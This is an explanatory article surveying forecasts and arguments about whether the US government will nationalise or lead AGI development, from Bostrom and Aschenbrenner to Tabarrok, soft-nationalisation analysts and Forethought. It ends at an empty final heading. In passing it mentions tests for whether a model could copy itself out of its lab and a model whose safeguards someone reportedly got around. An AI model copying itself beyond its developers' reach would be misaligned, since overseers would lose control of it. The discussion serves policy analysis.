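# Will governments take control of AGI development? How expectations formed and changed

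## What government control of AGI development can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. A handful of private companies, most of them American, lead the effort to build it. Since the 2010s, and far more since 2023, essayists, researchers, officials and forecasters have debated whether governments will leave that effort in private hands. Some expect officials to do little more than read safety reports, while others expect a state takeover like the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. Both groups talk about "government control", so defining the term makes their predictions easier to judge.

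Writers define AGI differently, and any date attached to it depends on the definition. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* contains the best-known prediction of a government AGI project, means a system that could compress ten years of progress in AI algorithms into less than one. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 report on a workshop where forecasters and policy specialists estimated the probability of such a project, replaces the term with a milestone called AIR-10, which is a system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at finding better algorithms and model designs. The workshop's organisers proposed a test in which some research teams, picked at random, would work for ten weeks without modern AI, others would work for one week with the candidate system, and judges who did not know which was which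 would compare the results. They admit that the test may never be run, in which case a panel of experts would decide whether the milestone had been reached.

Superintelligence, a stage beyond AGI, is AI far more capable than any person or organisation at nearly all intellectual work. One route from AGI to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems become good enough to do the research that improves AI, the improved systems do that research faster, and a decade of progress happens in a year or less. The workshop's organisers think such a quick jump is very plausible, but acknowledge that expert views are mixed. If it happened, a government that had not yet decided whether to take control of AGI development might have only months to decide.

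Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models; the usual American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The models they produce are sets of numbers called weights. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, but copying its weights costs almost nothing, so anyone with a copy and the hardware to run it has the model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals for AI law, describes weights as valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states. A lab's own government could also get a model by copying its weights, without taking over the lab's offices, staff or shares.

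### The ladder of control

Government control of AGI development comes in degrees. The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats formal seizure of a company as the extreme of a continuum, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) treats a single project under direct government control as the extreme of a similar one. Most of the measures that governments have tried or others have proposed fall into ten types: reporting duties, testing before release, licensing, defence contracts, classified access, a power to block models, equity stakes, joint ventures, legal compulsion and full ownership.

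The lowest level of control is a requirement to report information to the government. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president prioritise defence orders, direct supplies and demand information from firms. The order required developers of powerful models to report safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, no other binding federal rule specifically targeted frontier AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

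Testing before release gives officials temporary access to the model itself. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks labs to share models with advanced hacking abilities with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Gold, 2026, *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*). The scheme is voluntary. Classified benchmarks determine which models the order covers, and labs can work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who get early access (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*). The White House finished the detailed framework in August but had still not published it in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

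Under licensing, a company needs government approval to release a model, or perhaps even to train one. The voluntary scheme in the June order explicitly does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". China comes closer to licensing with its model filing and registration requirements, which The Cairo Review lists among the means by which Beijing steers private labs.

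A government can also exert control as a customer. Anthropic supplied its Claude models for national-security work on the condition that they not be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected, the dispute became public in early 2026, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company as a "supply chain risk". The underlying dispute was over whether the seller or the buyer sets the limits on use. Classified access goes further, because the state becomes a regular user of the model out of public view. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency, which handles US signals intelligence, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, with company engineers working inside the agency.

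Government control can also mean the power to block a model. In June 2026 the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, after officials came to believe that someone had found a way around its safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded that Washington now had the power and the willingness to stop a model from spreading, but no clear answer about who should decide or on what evidence. The power therefore existed in practice before anyone had written down how it works. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants it in law. He proposed on 10 June that the government should be able to block dangerous releases, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged the company's ideas far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. According to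 Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, he went further on 30 November, suggesting that the government could block training as well as release, and that labs should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. By early December no new law had followed.

Governments can take equity stakes in AI companies. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, writes that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of the company. The US government already holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and India may take a small share of Sarvam AI, a domestic developer, in return for public support. Kalash wants such stakes to carry little or no voting power and to be held in a separate public fund, partly because a government may hesitate to investigate a company it partly owns. Other advocates instead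 want a "golden share" that gives the government a veto when public safety is at risk. Kim mentions this idea in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, alongside a comparison with the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company founded in the 1930s.

In a joint venture, the state and the companies build the system together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership between the government, allied states and private firms, and compares it with a project the state runs alone. Its case for the partnership is largely financial. Companies and investors are already prepared to spend tens of billions of dollars, and the US government would probably rather include that spending in a larger project than replace it with public debt.

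Legal compulsion means that officials force a company to do the work. The DPA is again the standard example. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* defines compulsion narrowly, as requiring a legal instrument that makes the lab accept the job in the first place. Under its definitions, a deal is still a contract if the lab signs willingly and the president later uses the DPA to move the government's order to the front of the queue, or if the lab signs under heavy informal pressure.

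Some people advocate full government ownership, the strongest form of control. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it should be taken out of the hands of oligarchs. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, but the wording looks more like contingency planning than an imminent policy.

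The steps are only roughly in order. A non-voting stake of 5 per cent is a form of ownership, but it gives officials less say over a model than the power to block its release, while a golden share can carry a veto with almost no ownership. Governments can also combine steps or skip them, as Washington did when it restricted Fable 5 without having a licensing system.

### Nationalisation and the government-led project

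Total, or hard, nationalisation means the state takes ownership and full control of a private company or industry. Under soft nationalisation, the state increasingly controls labs that remain privately owned, through contracts, reporting duties, release conditions and similar measures. Several analysts think the soft form is more likely in the United States.

Soft nationalisation has no agreed starting point. The Cairo Review treats even the 2023 reporting order as movement along the "soft-nationalization path", although many industries report to regulators without being called softly nationalised. Kalash applies the term more broadly, to equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government purchases and export controls, and so concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already begun. The workshop report uses it much more narrowly, for a project that starts at one private lab and then moves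 to a government lab that completes it. That has not happened in the United States. Much of the disagreement about whether nationalisation is under way comes from these different definitions.

The concept of a government-led project is more useful for forecasting because it comes with a test that an outside observer could apply. The government must decide whether and when training starts and stops, and it must acquire the finished model and decide how to deploy it, if at all. Formal authority over starting and stopping training is enough, even if a company does all the work, including choosing the training data. The government does not need the only copy of the model, but it must be free to use its own copy as it likes. Regulating how the company uses the model does not count.

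The workshop's organisers give two imaginary cases that don't count as government control. In one, the White House receives daily reports on a company's training run and could halt it but never does, and the company finishes and deploys the model itself. The government has some power over training but doesn't end up with the model. In the other, a law requires companies to give the state a copy of any model they train that has certain military abilities, but officials have no part in the training. An arrangement that combined the two could count.

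This is a demanding standard. The testing scheme of June 2026 does not meet it, because officials examine a model whose training they did not direct. Neither does the restriction on Fable 5, which limited what a company could do with its own product. Even total nationalisation would not meet it if a government bought a lab the week after the lab finished an AIR-10 system, because the government would not have led the project to build it.

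The report divides government-led projects into five forms. In a consortium, the government coordinates two or more labs, whoever owns them. In the second form, a government lab does all the work. The report defines a government lab as one that is majority state-owned or has a majority of officials in its management or on its board. In the third, the project moves from a private lab to a government lab partway through, which is the report's narrow sense of nationalisation. In the last two, a single private lab does the work, either under a voluntary contract or under legal compulsion. The company stays private in both cases, so the state could direct the country's most important AI project without owning any shares in the company.

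### Will, should and could

Writers on this subject make three kinds of claim, often in the same paragraph. The first is that states will take control, a prediction that can be assessed using past behaviour, incentives and forecasting records. The second is that states should take control, which is a judgement about which arrangement would be safer or fairer. The third is that states could take control, which depends on their legal powers, money and competence. Many people hold one of these views without the others. For example, someone can expect a takeover while dreading it.

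Aschenbrenner predicts that some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028. Ackerman recommends public ownership, while Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) recommends against government control. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* describes what could happen if the US government started a project, private computing resources were combined in it, and spending on computing reached a share of national income similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme at their peaks.

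Predictions that governments will take control of AGI development are easily confused with proposals that they should. One author reports repeatedly hearing the question, "When the USA does a Manhattan Project for AI, should it include its allies?" Anyone who asks this has already assumed that the project will happen. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites this recommendation as evidence that the government may seek more control, but it is weak evidence because Congress is free to ignore the commission's advice.

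The workshop's organisers worry that overconfident talk of an imminent American project could become self-fulfilling, for instance by prompting other countries to start their own projects and setting off an arms race.

### The Manhattan Project in brief

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, comes up in nearly every version of this debate, whether or not the comparison suits AI. In August 1939 Albert Einstein, helped by the physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb was conceivable and that Germany was probably pursuing the research. Roosevelt heard the case in October and set up a committee, but progress was slow. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010) reports that the first federal money, in February 1940, was $6,000, and that private foundations paid for most of the early research at universities. In October 1941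 Roosevelt still limited his science chief, Vannevar Bush, to research and development. The full effort began in December 1941, when the attack on Pearl Harbor brought the country into the war and a high-level conference approved a new organisation for the work. Roosevelt gave his own approval, a handwritten "OK", on 19 January 1942, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. The Army Corps of Engineers took charge and General Leslie Groves managed the project. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the cost at $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, against an original estimate of about $148 million, with spending in the peak year equal to 0.4 per cent of US GDP. The first test took place in July 1945. A year later a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, replaced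 military command.

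## Essays that predicted a government takeover

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected states to act on AI much as Roosevelt had acted on the atomic bomb, only after scientists persuaded them it was possible. Bostrom wrote that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking hard for promising AI projects, presumably because almost everyone thought superintelligence was far off. If prestigious scientists came to believe that it might be imminent, the agencies would probably start to monitor the people working on it, and a project that made enough progress "could then be promptly nationalized". Politicians who took the danger seriously might also regulate or ban civilian work in sensitive areas.

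Bostrom hedged this more than later writers did. He thought monitoring was probable and nationalisation possible, and gave no date. He expected AI research to be hard to police because it needed only a personal computer, but frontier models turned out to need enormous computing clusters. He also argued that projects with a lot of physical equipment are easier to watch, so his case for state monitoring is stronger now than when he made it. Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, quotes the passage at length and finds it politically naive, partly because Bostrom seemed to assume that technology firms were not already entangled with the national-security state. If Carrigan is right, a government might get what it wants from firms it already works with, without nationalising them.

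In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom later recommended a different arrangement, in which one or more corporations build AGI, with shareholders in many countries and a government-set framework for responsible development. The design is partly meant to reduce the risk of expropriation, so he evidently still considered a takeover a real possibility.

### Proposals from 2023

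Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people were telling governments what to do about AI, but hardly any of them predicted a government takeover. They wanted officials to act, and several doubted that officials would.

The most common request was for regulation. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that could grant and revoke licences for "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". He also wanted independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself out of the lab. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he told Senator Mazie Hirono that what models could do in 2023 did not call for licences, but that they would be needed as AGI approached. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, asked for licensing or registration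 to cover the development of powerful models as well as their release, so a lab might need permission before training one. Senator Lindsey Graham aptly compared the idea to licensing nuclear power plants, which can still belong to private companies.

Six days after the hearing, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues went a little further in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that leading developers would need some way to coordinate. One option was for major governments to "set up a project that many current efforts become part of", and the other was a collective agreement to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. They also thought the world would eventually need an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The heads of a leading lab had publicly raised the possibility of a state-run merger a year before Aschenbrenner's essay, but only in half a sentence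 and without saying how likely it was.

Ian Hogarth, an investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, wanted to take AGI out of the market. His essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, which the *Financial Times* published in April 2023, describes a thought experiment called the Island, in which researchers could build God-like AI only in one highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks. Any other attempt would be illegal, and a system could leave the Island for commercial use only once its builders had proved it safe. His precedent was Cern, the European particle physics laboratory, where an intergovernmental organisation runs the research and nobody expects a profit. Hogarth owned a small stake in Anthropic and said he would support a practical plan to turn companies like it into a Cern-like body. He thought governments had until the end of 2023 to take control by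 regulating access to advanced chips, but he expected the race to continue until a catastrophe alerted them to the danger.

In *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, published in Politico in May 2023, Samuel Hammond (2023) asked Washington to bring together the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, hear their plans in confidence, and compel the companies to cooperate on safety research. He also proposed that the government build data centres with no connection to outside networks, where companies would have to train and test risky models.

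He gave the details a week later in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Officials in the Department of Energy or another civilian agency would oversee a compulsory joint venture, which would sort research into tiers, as biology laboratories do. The plan would not restrict existing models. For models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, companies would have to disclose their plans, submit to audits and keep the weights private. The largest training runs could take place only in secure, government-owned data centres. This last tier resembles the government-led project that forecasters later defined, although Hammond left nearly all commercial AI alone.

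Hammond wanted the project partly to speed up AI development. He estimated that GPT-4 had cost at most $200 million to train, compared with $24 billion in today's money for the Manhattan Project. He argued that a government could pay for models that no business would find worth building, and so learn years early what such models could do. That part of his argument became outdated as private investment grew. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* puts the yearly investment committed to Stargate, a private data-centre programme, at roughly $100 billion.

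Charles Jennings, who had run an AI company that worked with Caltech and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made the most far-reaching proposal. In *There's Only One Way To Control AI*, a 2023 Politico essay, he called on the federal government to take over the most advanced models and put them under a new "Humane AI Commission". He thought a pause would mainly help China, leaving AI to the market would be "like Truman entrusting nuclear bombs to Westinghouse", and ordinary regulation would be too slow. He also had little faith in Congress after years of briefing politicians, including a member who suggested to him that AI was a fad. He imagined the president who took office in January 2025 announcing a takeover within 100 days, like Roosevelt's temporary takeovers of parts of General Motors and the Kaiser shipyards during the Second World War. Donald Trump took office that month, and no takeover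 followed.

An op-ed in The Hill, *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*, responded to calls for nationalization by arguing that it would repeat mistakes that had stifled innovation before. This objection has little bearing on whether a frightened government would nationalize AI anyway.

### The reasoning behind "The Project"

People in Silicon Valley had talked about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how such an effort might work, based on interviews with more than 100 specialists. The idea reached a wider public in June 2024 with Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he dismisses licensing, safety standards and public computing for academics as a "category error", because they treat superintelligence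 as a product to regulate when he thinks it will be closer to a weapon.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expects an intelligence explosion soon afterwards. The whole chapter depends on this forecast, which he makes earlier in the series. Given the forecast, he offers five main reasons why a private company cannot be in charge.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's first argument for a government takeover in *Situational Awareness* is about military power. He thinks a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war, and that the entire American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. An adversary with superintelligence might have superhuman hackers, new biological weapons, or swarms of stealthy drones able to destroy the US nuclear deterrent before anyone could use it. The government would need the technology for defence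 before anything else, so he puts AGI in the same category as nuclear weapons rather than the internet.

Aschenbrenner also thought the labs' security was so poor that China could steal both a superintelligent model's weights and the research behind them. He doubted that a private company could ever withstand the full effort of a state intelligence service. Adequate security would mean vetting researchers, monitoring them constantly, making them work inside facilities built for classified material and guarding the data centres, and only a government can provide some of that. He considered this reason sufficient by itself. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that the labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party "in the next 12-24 months". That window closed in June 2026, though successful espionage is hard for outsiders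 to confirm or rule out.

Aschenbrenner also warns that once AI had automated most of a lab's staff, its chief executive could use superintelligence to overthrow the government without any employee's cooperation. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in command of the nuclear arsenal, or a nonprofit board deciding to seize it. He puts more trust in the government's institutions because they have lasted. Courts, elections and generals' habit of refusing illegal orders have long restrained the American military, whereas the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". The quotation presumably refers to November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman and had to take him back within days.

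Aschenbrenner argues that safety would suffer if private labs raced each other through an intelligence explosion, because any lab that slowed down to check its systems would fall behind. A single government project could instead use some of its lead to proceed more cautiously. He does not think regulation could achieve this, because he expects decisions to come too fast. For example, someone might have to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months because the safety measurements look ambiguous, on the same day that intelligence reports show China has stolen the weights. He compares this to fighting a war, and admits he is not confident a government project would handle it competently.

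Finally, he wants the United States to stop other countries and terrorist groups from building dangerous superintelligence. He proposes that a close alliance of democracies develop superintelligence together, modelled on the secret wartime agreement between Churchill and Roosevelt to pool their nuclear work. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own projects, an offer that only governments can make or enforce.

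### How and when he expected it to happen

Aschenbrenner knew that Washington was doing nothing like this in 2024, and he explains its inaction by comparing it to the early response to Covid. In late February 2020 he could see infections growing exponentially while almost nobody took the disease seriously, and the mayor of New York was encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. A few weeks later the country had shut down, and Congress was appropriating trillions of dollars, more than 10 per cent of GDP. He concludes that governments cannot see where an exponential trend is going, and that once the threat is close they respond with enormous force, but late and crudely.

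The analogy is good evidence that the US government can move quickly and spend a great deal, but weaker evidence about what form its action would take. In 2020 the government paid pharmaceutical companies to develop vaccines and left the companies in private hands.

He expected that by 2025 or 2026 AI would bring big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and outperform people with PhDs at raw problem-solving. By 2027 or 2028, AI agents would be automating software engineering. Scientists, executives and officials would gradually come to agree that AGI was near, much as physicists had about the atomic bomb. At some point there would be a frightening demonstration, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems by itself. He thought the discovery that Chinese spies had penetrated the labs was fairly likely to be a major part of the final trigger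 for a government takeover.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and that people in the Pentagon and Congress would start asking whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project. He expected the project to be under way by "late 26/27/28". The core research team, a few hundred people, would move to a secure location while the country built a trillion-dollar computing cluster at record speed. He expected the intelligence explosion to have begun by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence to exist by 2030. In early December 2026, at the start of his window, no such project existed.

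He has in mind something like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the labs, the big cloud companies and the government, rather than a military seizure of OpenAI. The Project "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization", he writes, though he allows that it might. The labs would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) agree to merge. Congress would have to approve the money, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's senior officials. Companies would return to civilian products once the danger had passed, as Boeing used what it learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner. He notes in a footnote that this would be unusually private by the standards of weapons of mass destruction, since no company may possess a finished nuclear weapon.

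This flexibility makes the prediction harder to score. An observer could check whether the leading labs had merged, Congress had provided trillions of dollars and researchers had moved to a secure site. But Aschenbrenner also makes a much looser claim, that superintelligence will "in some way" be primarily a matter of national security, and a handful of large defence contracts might satisfy that. The New Atlantis says that even Stargate, a private investment programme, looks like a step towards the Project. The forecasting workshop's test for a government-led project falls between his strict and loose versions.

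### Does the argument support a prediction?

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", and he titles his closing discussion "The Project is inevitable; whether it's good is not". But he also calls the Project the only sane option, and several sentences in the chapter begin "We will need the government to". The New Atlantis says he "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project, which seems fair.

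The country may need a government takeover of AGI development and still not get one. His reasons support a forecast only if officials also see the need in time and choose a takeover over less drastic remedies. Some of his five reasons support those two assumptions much more than others do.

Aschenbrenner's military reason best supports the prediction of a takeover. States have strong incentives to obtain decisive weapons, whatever their officials think about AI safety or an intelligence explosion. The risk of theft also supports the prediction somewhat, because a public spying scandal would put pressure on members of Congress who had never thought about AGI. The chain of command does too, since officials tend to dislike private rivals to their power and might act out of self-interest even if the constitutional argument did not persuade them. The safety and nonproliferation reasons mostly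 describe what a wise government would do, and Aschenbrenner expects the actual government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted".

Aschenbrenner offers little direct evidence about how officials will think. He is "sure" that people in Washington will see superintelligence as he does once its importance is clear. He also reports that friends in San Francisco were surprised by the idea of the Project, but that most found it obvious once they had considered it. These friends largely shared his view of what the labs were building, and none of them would be making the decision.

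The historical analogies are more useful, but they imply very different delays. Covid took the government from complacency to emergency in a few weeks. The bomb took 28 months from Einstein's letter to the full-scale effort, or about nine months counting from March 1941, when by Aschenbrenner's account the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable. If the sombre mood arrives at the end of 2026, the Project would begin in early 2027 with the Covid delay, in autumn 2027 with the nine-month delay, and in spring 2029 with the 28-month delay. By spring 2029, on his own schedule, the intelligence explosion would already have started. He acknowledges that it is an open variable whether the government wakes up a couple of years early or in the middle of the explosion, and he uses his forecast that the Project is inevitable as a reason to start it early.

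### The replies

In *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) accepts that investment in AI will grow enormously, that this will be enough to produce AGI, and that AGI will be essential to military competition, but he denies that a government project must follow. He compares AGI to electricity. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, and a country without it would lose any modern war, yet no government ran a Manhattan Project for it, and most production remains private. Steel, explosives, computing and the internet are similar cases. Tabarrok argues that governments protect their military advantage by keeping the last few steps of production secret. Anyone can buy electricity, but nobody can build a B-2 bomber without particular engineers and blueprints. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the government controls so much of the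 supply chain.

Tabarrok thinks the need for a takeover depends on how much work it takes to turn a general AI model into something militarily useful. If a model is like electricity, the secrets will be in the tools and data that the military adds to it, and the government can leave the labs alone. If a model is a weapon as soon as training ends, Aschenbrenner is right. Tabarrok supports the first view with Aschenbrenner's own figures, in which GPT-4 alone solved about 2 per cent of the problems on a software engineering benchmark, but 14 to 23 per cent inside Devin, a product that gave it tools and let it work in steps.

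Two years later, Tabarrok's reasoning looks weaker, at least in cybersecurity. In 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Mythos because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and a model like that is dangerous in the hands of almost anyone who can run it. Events so far fit his conclusion better, since the US government responded with voluntary testing and the restriction on Fable 5 but did not take over the lab.

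Some readers objected to the electricity analogy. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argued that electricity and the internet have no single hard step that a government could guard, whereas nuclear weapons have uranium enrichment and AGI has chips and a cluster costing around $100 billion. Tools and workflows built around a model are easy to copy, so guarding them would achieve little, and a thief who takes the weights skips the expensive step. The same commenter separated two parts of Aschenbrenner's claim. Military and intelligence involvement seemed inevitable, and to some extent already visible, while nationalisation followed by a Manhattan Project seemed plausible but open to dispute. Most of the disagreement since 2024 has been about the second part.

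Later in 2024, the analysts who proposed soft nationalisation agreed with Aschenbrenner that advanced AI would worry national-security officials and that the US government would respond by tightening its control, but they disagreed about the method. Nuclear research in 1942 was small and had no customers, while the AI industry already had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of workers. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion and had built their labs into the rest of their businesses, and Nvidia, which supplied most of the chips, was worth about $3 trillion. Buying or seizing companies of that size would be extraordinarily expensive, and shareholders would fight it in court and in Congress. American policymakers had also favoured private competition since the 1980s and would worry that a takeover might cost the country its lead. That worry would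 discourage a takeover whether or not nationalisation actually stifles innovation, as the op-ed in The Hill claimed.

These analysts expected the government to use policy levers one at a time, as new worries arose, and to turn to total nationalisation only as a last resort. They described thirteen groups of levers, ranging from reports on training runs to security clearances for researchers, government seats on company boards and outright purchase. In the first of their three imagined scenarios, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away top researchers with huge salaries, and Washington restricts where key researchers can travel and work. In the second, set in 2029, China makes a breakthrough in autonomous drones, and the government puts its own people on the labs' boards and requires permits for advanced chips. In the third, set in 2035, a biotech start-up accidentally makes lethal viruses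 easy to design, and the government buys it outright. The big labs stay private in all three scenarios.

Their case against a sudden seizure is strong, but Aschenbrenner did not predict one. They describe him as expecting the government to consolidate and nationalise all frontier research, although he had said that contracts and a joint venture would be enough. They still differ from him in expecting control to build up one lever at a time, perhaps without the labs ever merging, while he expects one crisis to bring most of it at once. Their prediction, like the loose version of his, is hard to disprove if any additional lever counts as soft nationalisation. Hammond seems to have moved in their direction. In a 2026 article, *What AI nationalization could really look like*, he calls a route short of taking control of a company "the much more likely pathway", because it is easier and cheaper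 for Washington.

Trent Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (Lawfare, August 2024) argues that the forecast of AGI by 2027 depends on several leaps of faith. Aschenbrenner had compared GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, but Kannegieter objected that high-school students do not invent legal cases or recommend thickening pizza sauce with glue. He denied that language models could reason at all, citing GPT-4's accuracy of under 10 per cent at arithmetic with five or more digits and a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43 per cent against a human average of 84. He also expected high-quality training data to run short and doubted that researchers would soon stop models from making things up.

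Later progress has made most of Kannegieter's evidence about reasoning out of date, so this is now the weakest part of his reply. His warning about what leaders believe has held up better. If they think superintelligence will decide the fate of nations within three years, he writes, they could justify almost anything, including nationalising the labs and excluding foreign researchers. He compares this to the domino theory, which helped lead the United States into Vietnam. He also notes that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis. Kannegieter disputes the timing but accepts that a government convinced of it might well take over. Bostrom had made the same point in 2014, when he argued that nationalisation would depend on how close prestigious scientists believed the technology was, whether or not they were right.

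A government could also become convinced too late. In the LessWrong discussion of Tabarrok's essay, one commenter suggested that the first AI system to alarm officials might also be the one that can do AI research. By then, chips, code and capable models might be so widely available that seizing one lab would gain the government only about a year. On this view, government control is more likely if AI can do many ordinary jobs for several years before it can improve itself, because officials could use that time to take control of the big computing clusters. Aschenbrenner's timeline leaves little time between those two stages.

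Another participant replied that officials could still walk into a lab during the take-off and suggest working together, without any announcement. A later essay, *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, develops that possibility with an imagined scene in which officials tell a lab that their interest is "nothing official" and that they would rather keep Congress and the president out of it. This kind of control would not require a merger, a desert laboratory or an appropriation, and outsiders might not learn of it for years.

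## Arguments over whether one state-led project would be safer

Aschenbrenner expected the Project partly because he thought it would be safer than a contest between private labs. He argued that a government running the only serious effort could protect the model weights properly and use some of its lead to proceed more cautiously. A small literature has examined that claim since late 2024. Nobody has run an AGI project of this kind, so the evidence consists of reasoning about incentives, a few simple mathematical models and interviews with security specialists.

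Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, set out both sides in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which considered what would change if the United States and its allies merged all their AGI efforts into one. Forethought found the overall balance very unclear, and its best guess was that merging would do more harm than good. The arguments concern how centralising would affect racing, the theft of model weights, safety work, and who ends up with power.

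### Racing

Merging the western labs would relieve the pressure to skimp on testing, but Forethought thinks the benefit is smaller than it first appears. Teams inside one project could still race each other, and a regulator could restrain several labs without merging them. Competition can also raise standards. Labs have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible than their rivals, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

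The fair comparison is between a single project and several labs under decent regulation. Forethought admits that such regulation may never arrive, because it is hard to write good rules for such a new field. Two years later, the main American scheme for testing models is still voluntary, which slightly strengthens the case for a single project. But merging the labs poses practical problems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its open research questions what would persuade companies to join a national project and how Washington could prohibit projects that refused to comply.

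The effect on rivalry with China is harder to judge. If one project pooled all western computing power, it could move faster and lengthen the American lead, leaving more room to slow down later. But China might merge its own labs in response, perhaps more efficiently. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might also try to slow it down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. And politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it awkward to pause it when a pause mattered most. Forethought guesses that merging would probably intensify the race with China.

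Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a more forceful case in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind an American crash programme, but argue that they make it extremely dangerous. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. The case for racing depends on both, because rivals could keep up and nobody would have to be first if the military benefits arrived gradually, and other governments would not be racing if they did not understand the technology.

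If both assumptions hold and Washington starts a project, China and Russia would realise that a finished superintelligence could neutralise their nuclear forces, which would give them a strong reason to stop it first. They might consider a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. Rivals might not have noticed what is at stake, but then the United States would have no race to win. Washington might hide its progress, but a project that needed so much construction and electricity would be hard to conceal. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that the United States had no time left for safety. Espionage creates a further dilemma, because China keeps pace if its spies can get into the project and has more reason to attack if they can't.

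This argument is strong against anyone who shares both assumptions, as Aschenbrenner does. It is weaker as a prediction of war, because attacking a nuclear power is very dangerous. Katzke and Futerman concede that full nuclear retaliation would be as bad for the attacker as losing the race, and rely on the possibility that a limited attack would stay limited. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report a more basic doubt from the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. They reply that governments might attack hastily in a crisis even if the fear of a disarming strike were unfounded.

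### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

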